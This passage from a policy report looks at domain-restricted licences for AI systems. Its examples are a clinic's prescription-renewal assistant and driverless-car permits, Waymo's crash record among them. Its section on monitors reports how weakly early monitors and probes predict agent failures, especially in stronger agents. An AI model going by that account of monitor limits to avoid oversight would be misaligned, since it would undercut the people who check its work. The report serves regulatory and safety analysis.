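One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It succeeded nine times on the first task and once on the second. A predictor could ignore the runs themselves and give every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Its AUROC over all 20 runs would be 0.90 because it separates the hard task from the easy one. Within either task its AUROC would be 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same number, so it can't distinguish those that fail from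 those that succeed.

The team then analysed large collections of repeated runs, in which between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs had produced both successes and failures. In the collections they checked, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs from different pairs, so the score mostly reflected differences in difficulty. The figures below come from 80,036 programming runs by three Llama models. The later rows cover fewer runs, because some had already ended.

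| Basis of the prediction | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate only, without seeing the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Neither published monitors nor probes of a model's internal activity did much better in the early turns. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were harder to predict in stronger agents. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for regulators, who will mostly be asked to license strong agents.

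Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how useful the predictions were by replaying recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. One agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated chance of success and how much of the budget each would use, compared with 53 when it took them in order. For a second agent, adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns did not improve results. Early stopping helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, and the early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

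For the clinic, this suggests intervening mostly before the assistant starts, by sending the types of request it handles badly to a clinician. ADeLe could help identify those types, since it too gives every run of a question the same forecast. The 0.84 threshold isn't suitable for the clinic, because a missed failure wasted computing time in the replay but could injure someone there. A needless interruption takes a clinician only a few minutes, so a weaker signal might be worth acting on. The signal also grows as a run proceeds, so a check just before the renewal takes effect is probably better than one near the start.

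### Counting harmful errors separately

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, had models answer simulated patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy. Raters with medical training marked an error as harmful if following the advice could spoil the preparation, break a rule about medication or fasting, or get the procedure cancelled. OpenAI's o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4.1 (15 of 231 against 23 of 250), but ten of o3's answers were harmful, compared with nine of GPT-4.1's. A regulator comparing only accuracy would prefer o3, even though it gave harmful answers no less often than GPT-4.1.

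Errors can be far more common than harmful errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions and found unsupported content in 90% of the answers. Only 13% of the answers contained something that could change a patient's treatment, and most of the rest had problems such as untraceable references. Rates of unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100% across the models, while rates of content that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because 45 of the questions contained something invented. Allaf and Ozcan also drew the line between the severity tiers themselves.

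*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a larger clinical study, based 100 cases on real requests for specialist advice. To grade severity, a panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 (should not be done, severe harm if it is) to 9 (should be done, severe harm if it is not). An error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed. In the study's 2026 revision, the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if a doctor had followed it as a complete plan. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. That share may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

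Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. This matters for the clinic's safe fallback, because leaving the prescription alone could be the most dangerous option if the drug is a blood thinner and the clinician on duty is slow to respond. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately for six models, and all six did more harm through omissions.

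A single score weighted by severity can hide rare but serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1, then multiply the average weight by the violation rate and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits high-severity violations, such as exposing a customer's private data, in 1% of tasks. The researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. A licence could go further and set a limit for each grade of harm.

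### Knowing when not to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, which for the clinic's assistant means passing the request to a clinician. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option". Researchers describe the trade-off using coverage, the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 requests and gets 24 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. If it answers all 1,000 and gets 60 wrong, the figures are 100% and 6%.

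Whether the cautious assistant or the one that answers everything is better depends on how serious an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) represents this with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero, so the average score is coverage × (1 − risk − τ). At τ = 0.5, one error cancels one right answer, and the assistant that answers everything scores higher, 0.44 to 0.38. At τ = 0.95, one error cancels 19 right answers. The cautious assistant then scores 0.016, while the one that answers everything scores −0.01, which is worse than the zero it would get by refusing every request.

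Ordinary scores implicitly set how much an abstention counts against a system. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate treats it as a right one. The paper instead compares methods at the same coverage. A licence could similarly require, say, at most 1% error while the assistant answers at least 70% of requests.

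Current models abstain more readily than GPT-4 did in the 2024 study. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that scientists can run on their own computers, reports results for three open models. Two Qwen models answered about 93% of one set of answerable questions and got 5% to 7% of those wrong. The smaller gpt-oss-20b answered 63% and got 10% wrong. All three almost always declined to answer questions about fabricated references.

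A missing reference is a fairly obvious reason to stop, but it is harder for a system to detect that its answer about a real patient is wrong. Kaumenova and colleagues used a second model as a filter, which judged each answer about colonoscopy preparation and replaced the doubtful ones with advice to contact a health care provider. This cut the harmful answers from Mistral Large, the weakest model, from 33 to 11, but it removed only one each from GPT-4.1 and o3. The study also didn't count needless referrals against the filter.

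Results from Rabanser and colleagues help to explain why. Abstention depends on telling likely successes from likely failures. When the team asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, recent models gave percentages that matched their overall success rates much better than older models' did. Recent models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

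The error rate also depends on how developers measure confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two signals from a small Qwen model, one based on the probabilities it gave to its own words and one from asking it to check its answer. When the model answered 80% of a set of science questions, the second signal reduced the error rate from 37% to 27%. On a test of common misconceptions, it reduced the rate only from 44% to 40%. A licence that relies on abstention would therefore have to specify the confidence signal and the cut-off as well as the model.

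The clinic would also need to measure coverage for each slice. An assistant that answers 80% of all requests might still refer nearly every request from patients over 80 to a person, so those patients would wait a day for each renewal while others got theirs at once.

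## Grading the risk of a deployment setting

A regulator can grade the risk of a setting before looking at any system's results, then use the grade to set how good those results must be. Car makers and medical-device regulators already work in roughly this order, and the EU's AI Act applies a coarser version to AI in general.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazardous events, each of which combines a fault with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out while someone is driving in the dark on a winding country road.

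Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that engineers rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the driving situation is. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and covers only what the driver can do, not what the car's electronics can do.

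The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the safety requirements are. Events that fall below A need only ordinary quality management. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full grid, in which the level depends on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A zero on any scale removes the event from the process.

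Losing both headlights on the country road could kill someone (S3). Suppose people drive on such roads at night fairly often (E3) and most of them could not keep the car on the road (C3). The sum is 9, so the lighting system has to meet ASIL C. If a fault can put out only one lamp, most drivers could probably slow down and stop (C1), and the requirement drops to ASIL A.

Adding up the ratings is mechanical, but assigning them takes judgement, and those above are only illustrative. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), from the engineering standards body SAE, offers a method and example results, but only for collision hazards linked to motion control in passenger cars.

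The sum does not include the probability that the headlights will fail, since exposure measures only how often the car is on a dark, winding road. Engineers can therefore set the requirement before they know how reliable the headlights are. This approach would suit language models, whose failure rates are hard to know in advance.

Adding the scores also involves a value judgement, because one step of severity counts as much as one step of exposure. A common event with the mildest class of injury (S1, E4, C3) and a rare event that can kill (S3, E2, C3) both get a B. Anyone who designs a grid for AI systems will have to make similar trade-offs, and it would be better to make them openly.

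### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of national regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) uses a grid to sort software by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the decision. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
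|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone or something will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it aids a treatment or diagnosis or guides the next step, and "informs" management if its output will not trigger any action in the near term. A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A condition is serious if treatment matters for avoiding irreversible harm but there is normally time to notice a bad recommendation.

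Software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in Category IV. A program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in Category II, and one that stores blood-pressure readings for later review is in Category I. These categories have no legal force of their own, and each country keeps its own classification.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. Domain-restricted licences are based on the same idea.

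### The clinic's assistant at three grades

The model behind the clinic's assistant could draft replies for a clinician to edit, recommend renewals for a clinician to approve, or issue renewals without review. The table gives one reasonable reading of the 2014 grid. It classes high blood pressure as a serious condition and clotting disorders treated with blood thinners as critical.

| Use of the model | Blood-pressure tablets | Blood thinner | How an error reaches the patient |
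|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply that summarises the record | I | II | A clinician sends the draft without spotting the error |
| Recommends a renewal | II | III | A clinician approves a bad recommendation |
| Issues the renewal unreviewed | III | IV | Nobody has to do anything |

Another grader might call high blood pressure non-serious, since it usually progresses slowly and doctors can manage it well. An unreviewed renewal would then be in Category II. But IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. Patients write to the assistant themselves, so unless the clinician on duty counts as support, the same renewal would be in Category IV. Because two careful graders could place the same use two categories apart, a licensing authority would need to publish worked examples, as SAE does for cars.

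When software covers several conditions, IMDRF assigns it the highest category that any of them would get. One blood thinner among the clinic's 40 listed drugs would put the whole assistant in Category IV. The clinic could remove that drug and face lighter requirements for the other 39, which is a good incentive to keep settings narrow.

The IMDRF grid does not directly cover whether an action can be undone. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without people) from its agency (what it can see and change) and give each five levels. At agency level 4, an agent can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as a pending record, and at level 5 it can make ones that are hard to reverse, such as a final submission or a payment. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, so a renewal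 that a clinician has approved is just as hard to take back as one that the assistant issued alone.

The clinic could use this distinction by having the assistant create pending renewals that reach the pharmacy only after two hours. Until then, anyone who notices a mistake can easily cancel the renewal. The delay helps only if someone checks the renewals, and it does nothing for a patient who has already taken the tablets. Safin and Balta also argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the less it should be able to change, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that reads the clinic's records overnight and lists overdue blood tests could run without approval at every step because it changes nothing.

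Human review lowers the risk only if the reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose the assistant recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician who spends two minutes on each might catch 16 of the mistakes, but would need about 33 hours. A clinician who approves the list in batches might catch four. Batch approval would then let 16 mistakes through, which is closer to the 20 with no review than to the four with careful review, although both kinds of review count as a recommendation in the grid. IMDRF suggests asking whether users have enough time to review the basis for the output. A regulator could go further and have the clinic run a trial that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations, count how many the clinicians catch, and withdraw the rest before they take effect.

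The 2025 document also advises regulators to categorise software before they take risk controls into account. The clinic's drug-blocking software and weekly sample checks would then not lower the assistant's grade, but would count later as evidence that it meets the requirements of that grade. This seems right, because otherwise an applicant could lower the requirements by promising safeguards that might not work. A clinician's approval is harder to classify, since it is both a safeguard and part of the intended use. It would be reasonable to let approval lower the grade only where a trial has shown that the reviewers catch most errors.

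### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act grades systems mainly by their intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, including the context and conditions. (The provider is roughly the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.) The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws, such as those for medical devices, and needs a third-party assessment. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

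General-purpose systems are hard to classify under this scheme because their providers may not name a particular purpose. Under the non-binding draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

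Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the clinic subscribes to an assistant sold for office work and instructs it to renew prescriptions. Whether this new purpose makes the system high-risk would depend on medical-device law. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one also becomes its provider.

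A small clinic could hardly carry out those duties without the vendor's help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors can therefore easily avoid the work, and the deployers who know the least about the model may end up with the most responsibility for it. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model inside it. The clinic might get the information that way if the supplier is willing to sign.

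None of the main high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Are the labels too crude?

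Broad labels group together uses with very different risks. A hospital might use one model both to rearrange appointments and to adjust doses, and the label "health" covers both. The EU's classes can also miss differences in autonomy. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. An assistant that recommends renewals could therefore be in the same class as one that issues them, whereas the IMDRF grid puts them one category apart.

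Since the EU's amendments, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, service efficiency or user assistance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The EU made this change partly because the old definition risked covering systems that did not justify the high-risk label. The exception matters more than the label here because it requires someone to ask what happens when the system fails. A licence could start from the same question, and the sector would then mainly determine which regulator handles the application.

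### Small harms in large numbers

Suppose the assistant needlessly refers 5% of requests to a clinician. Each referral delays the patient by a day and takes three minutes of the clinician's time. No grid would give this a high grade. But if 1,000 clinics each handle 1,000 requests a month, the monthly total is 50,000 delays and 2,500 hours of clinicians' time. ISO 26262 also leaves out scale, because its measure of exposure covers one vehicle's driving situations and not how many vehicles the company sells.

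Some harms may not be visible in single cases. If the assistant is slightly too willing to renew sleeping tablets, each renewal could look defensible, and the pattern would show up only in the total number of renewals.

A regulator could respond by limiting the number of cases a licence covers, or by raising the grade once the total passes a threshold. It would also need to compare the totals with what happens without the assistant. If the clinics' staff currently delay 8% of requests by a day, the assistant's 5% is an improvement. Risk grades leave such benefits out, and IMDRF advises regulators to weigh them separately.

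### The same error at every clinic

Deployers that share a model may also share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about ten clinics will have one in a typical year, and hardly ever more than 20. If all the failures come from a single flaw in the shared model, all 1,000 clinics will have one in one year out of 100, and none will in the other 99. The average is ten failures per year in both cases, and each clinic gets the same grade, because the grid is applied to one clinic at a time.

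The second case is worse in practice. Neighbouring hospitals can absorb the patients from ten clinics, but not from 1,000. The safe fallback could also fail. If the developer withdraws the model overnight, every clinic will send all its requests to clinicians on the same morning, and a clinician who normally handles 200 referrals may face 1,000.

Real deployments fall between the two cases, since clinics differ in their patients, records, instructions and surrounding software. Buying models from different developers should reduce shared errors, though perhaps less than hoped, because Prunty and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two companies' models. A second model that checks the first might therefore miss its errors.

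Sharing a model also makes rare errors easier to catch. One clinic could easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals, but it would turn up about 100 times a month across the 1,000 clinics. If they pool their reports, the regulator can find the flaw quickly and the developer can fix it everywhere at once. This requires someone to keep a register of which licences depend on which model. The regulator could then also demand stronger evidence as a model's market share grows, and require developers to release updates to a few clinics first. Grading by setting can't provide these protections, so the regulator would have to add them.

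### Unknown probabilities

There is no generally accepted way to estimate the probability that software will fail. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why methods from hardware do not carry over. Hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, coming from the design and recurring whenever the conditions that trigger them do. Khlaaf thinks hardware methods suit machine-learning models even less, and that general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to assess the risk until the operating conditions are defined.

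IMDRF suggests avoiding the problem by setting the probability of software failure to 1. The assessor assumes that the assistant will at some point renew the wrong drug, then asks how bad that would be and what else would have to go wrong before the patient came to harm. As with the headlights, the grade then does not depend on the system's reliability.

This makes grading possible, but a regulator who has put unreviewed renewals in Category III still has to decide whether this assistant is safe enough for that category, which requires an estimate of how often it fails. Such an estimate is possible even when failures are systematic. If the assistant always mishandles patients who mention fainting, and one request in 500 mentions it, the clinic will see a steady failure rate of about 0.2%. That rate depends on both the assistant and the clinic's patients, so it could double during a heatwave,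 when more people faint, even if the software stays the same.

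## Operational design domains in automated driving

How often a driverless car fails depends on its surroundings as well as its software, and the same is true of the clinic's assistant. Engineers therefore state in advance the conditions a car can handle, and some regulators write those conditions into its permit. These permits are domain-restricted licences already in use, and several years of crash data are public.

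The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE's J3016 standard. *ODD-diLLMma*, by Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, quotes it as the operating conditions in which a particular system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can restrict weather, place and time of day, or require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. One car can have several ODDs, perhaps one for parking and another for motorways.

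J3016 also grades automation by level. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, a Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions but needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over. A Level 4 car needs no such person as long as it stays in its specified conditions. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and none exists yet.

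### Writing an ODD

ISO (2023) published a list of ODD attributes in its standard 34503 so that developers, insurers and city councils can describe a domain in the same terms. The list has three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as zones, road types, lanes, signs, surfaces and junctions, as well as temporary structures. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard also calls for objective boundaries, so "heavy rain" would have to be defined by a numerical threshold.

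An ODD for a hypothetical robotaxi service might look like this.

| Attribute | Limit | How the operator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 square miles of one city | Satellite positioning and a detailed map |
| Roads | Paved public streets; no freeways or railway crossings | Map |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | The car's speedometer |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Clock |
| Weather | Rain up to 5 mm an hour; visibility of at least 150 metres; no snow or ice | Forecasts, rain sensor, range of the laser scanners |
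| Road surface | No standing water deeper than 5 cm | Cameras, laser scanners, flood warnings |
| Temporary conditions | Marked lane closures allowed; no police officers directing traffic | Cameras, city notices, remote staff |
| Connectivity | A working data link to remote staff | Continuous test of the link |

A car can check its position or the time against these limits almost perfectly. It is much harder to judge the depth of muddy water from a moving car, or to tell a police officer directing traffic from one crossing the road. An ODD can therefore be precisely defined but hard to enforce.

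Published ODDs are often imprecise. Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed the public descriptions of ten commercial systems. General Motors excluded "rain" from the ODD of its Super Cruise system, while comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, excluded "heavy rain". Most of the Tesla features they compared excluded heavy rain, but the beta version of Full Self-Driving excluded rain. A driver could not tell from these terms whether the systems differed in a drizzle.

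Written conditions can also allow situations that nobody intended. One image in comma.ai's data showed a hiking trail, which violated none of the conditions in the company's ODD. The team also examined 500 images from that data on which three versions of the software disagreed sharply about how far to turn the wheel, so at least one was probably wrong. About 29% of these images were inside the ODD. An ODD is the developer's claim about where a system works, and a regulator still has to test that claim.

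### Leaving the domain

The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions the developer designed the car to handle. The permitted domain is what a regulator allows, and it may be narrower. Suppose a company designs a car for both streets and freeways, but its permit covers only streets. Driving on a clear freeway would violate the permit even though the car was designed for it. The car would also be outside its ODD on a permitted street that was under a foot of water.

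The water is part of the current operational domain, ISO's term for the conditions around the car at that moment. The target operational domain is the full range of conditions that a car may meet where its operator sends it. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover everything in that range, so it asks for an objective boundary and a way to respond when the car crosses it.

Monitoring means comparing current conditions with the domain's limits throughout the trip. The operator can foresee some domain exits well in advance. If snow is forecast for six, it can call its cars back at five. Other exits happen within seconds, as when a car comes over a hill into fog. The car then must perform a fallback manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition, the driving term for a safe fallback. It might pull over, switch on its hazard lights and contact remote staff.

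The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains its current rules, lists several acceptable responses. A driver in the car or at a remote desk can take over, or the car can stop by itself, move out of the traffic lanes, or continue to a safer place to stop. The best choice depends on where the car is, since stopping at once may be fine on a quiet street but very dangerous on a freeway.

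None of this helps if the car doesn't detect that it has left its domain. If its detection is too sensitive, it will stop needlessly and block traffic. A regulator should therefore ask for the rates of both errors, just as the clinic's regulator would want to know how many dangerous requests the assistant renews and how many routine ones it refers.

### How permits use the ODD

In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to run paid driverless services. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives the terms. All three companies may operate only in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and only within the operational design domain that the authority approved. They need its approval to change that domain. They must also report crashes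 and give first responders a 24-hour contact. The approved area includes the main airport, but companies need separate permission from the county's aviation department to serve it.

Each permit also caps the company's fleet for the first 12 months, at 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. Unlike a risk grid for a single setting, a cap limits the total harm a shared fault can cause while evidence accumulates. Federal regulators also set a cap in July when they approved Zoox's cars, which have no steering wheels. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years.

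Nevada's cap for Tesla is five times as large as its cap for Waymo, and the authority's announcement doesn't explain why. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that publishes the driverless miles needed to calculate a crash rate, so one would expect its cap to be the largest if the caps reflected public evidence.

Two California agencies issue permits for automated vehicles. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, meaning use outside a testing programme. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

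The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. Because 50,000 miles is far too few to measure how often a car injures people, much depends on the quality of that argument.

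An applicant must identify the ODD and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. It must also list the conditions in which the cars do not work reliably and describe how they react to those conditions. Once it has a permit, it needs an amendment before it adds a new area, road type or vehicle model, changes the operating hours, removes a restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. For light vehicles, an amendment usually requires another 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that require an amendment does not include updates to the driving software, although an update can change how a car behaves on every street it already uses.

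A California deployment permit has no expiry date, but the DMV can narrow it. It can reduce the fleet size, operating area or hours, exclude a type of road or weather, or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. Local emergency officials can also close an area temporarily, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it, so the permitted domain can change during a trip.

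Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving features nationally for stated locations and circumstances, and a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act's safety target is at least that of a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than that of the average driver. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, sets outer limits for all manufacturers, and each declares its own operating domain within them. The regulation's speed limit was initially 60 km/h and later rose to 130 km/h.

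### The crash record

Waymo widened its domain city by city. It began public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, followed by a small service in Austin in 2024. According to company figures cited by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) in *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

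Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million miles across five areas by June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three where human drivers would have had 58. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

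Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers deserves an outside check, and Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made one for 2021 to 2024. Until federal rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the reports on 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction that Waymo reported.

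The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Austin contributed few miles to the IIHS study, so its figure means little. In San Francisco, the Waymo and IIHS comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different baselines. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on crowded central streets, the IIHS method makes them look worse than they are. A licence that uses the standard "safer than a human driver" would have to specify the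 drivers and streets used for comparison.

Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward because about a third of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be roughly 75%. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general.

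Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that about half of all driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so fewer people were there to get hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore explained about two-fifths of the gap in severity, though this doesn't affect the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often.

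The studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. They also support widening a domain in stages, because good performance in one city was a fair guide to performance in the next. Across the five areas, Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

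The published safety record of Waymo's driverless cars did not necessarily apply to every kind of road. Waymo's human baseline leaves out freeways, and IIHS excluded them because the driverless cars did not use them during the study period. Neither comparison shows how the cars perform in snow, which is rare in the cities studied. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, the published record did not cover that part of its operating domain.

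No comparable record exists for Tesla. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and ten crashes could be a good result over 20 million miles or a terrible one over 200,000. Jang tried to avoid this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Relatively few of the driverless cars' crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a company's cars crash too often. Moreover, Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 crashes under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation.

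### Rare events inside the permitted area

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. School buses are common in Austin, but Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the city's school district recorded 20 cases in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped bus. The cars were on permitted streets, and no one could have predicted the problem from the map.

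*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the affected software as versions from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. An update therefore seems to have introduced the defect, and California's list of amendments does not include this kind of change.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Time of day is a standard ODD attribute, so this would have been an easy way to narrow the domain. Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Bus Fleet reports that the district had already counted five violations after Waymo wrote that updates were in place.

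The fixes were not sufficient. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026, a month after the recall. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The human check made the car's response worse, because an agent in Michigan answered "No" and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

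In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a regulator who looked only at crash rates would have missed the problem.

Flooding was a clearer case of domain exit. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove into the water. The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Waymo also restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. Narrowing the domain is crude, since it keeps cars off some unflooded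 roads in wet weather, but it is quick and doesn't require the car to recognise deep water.

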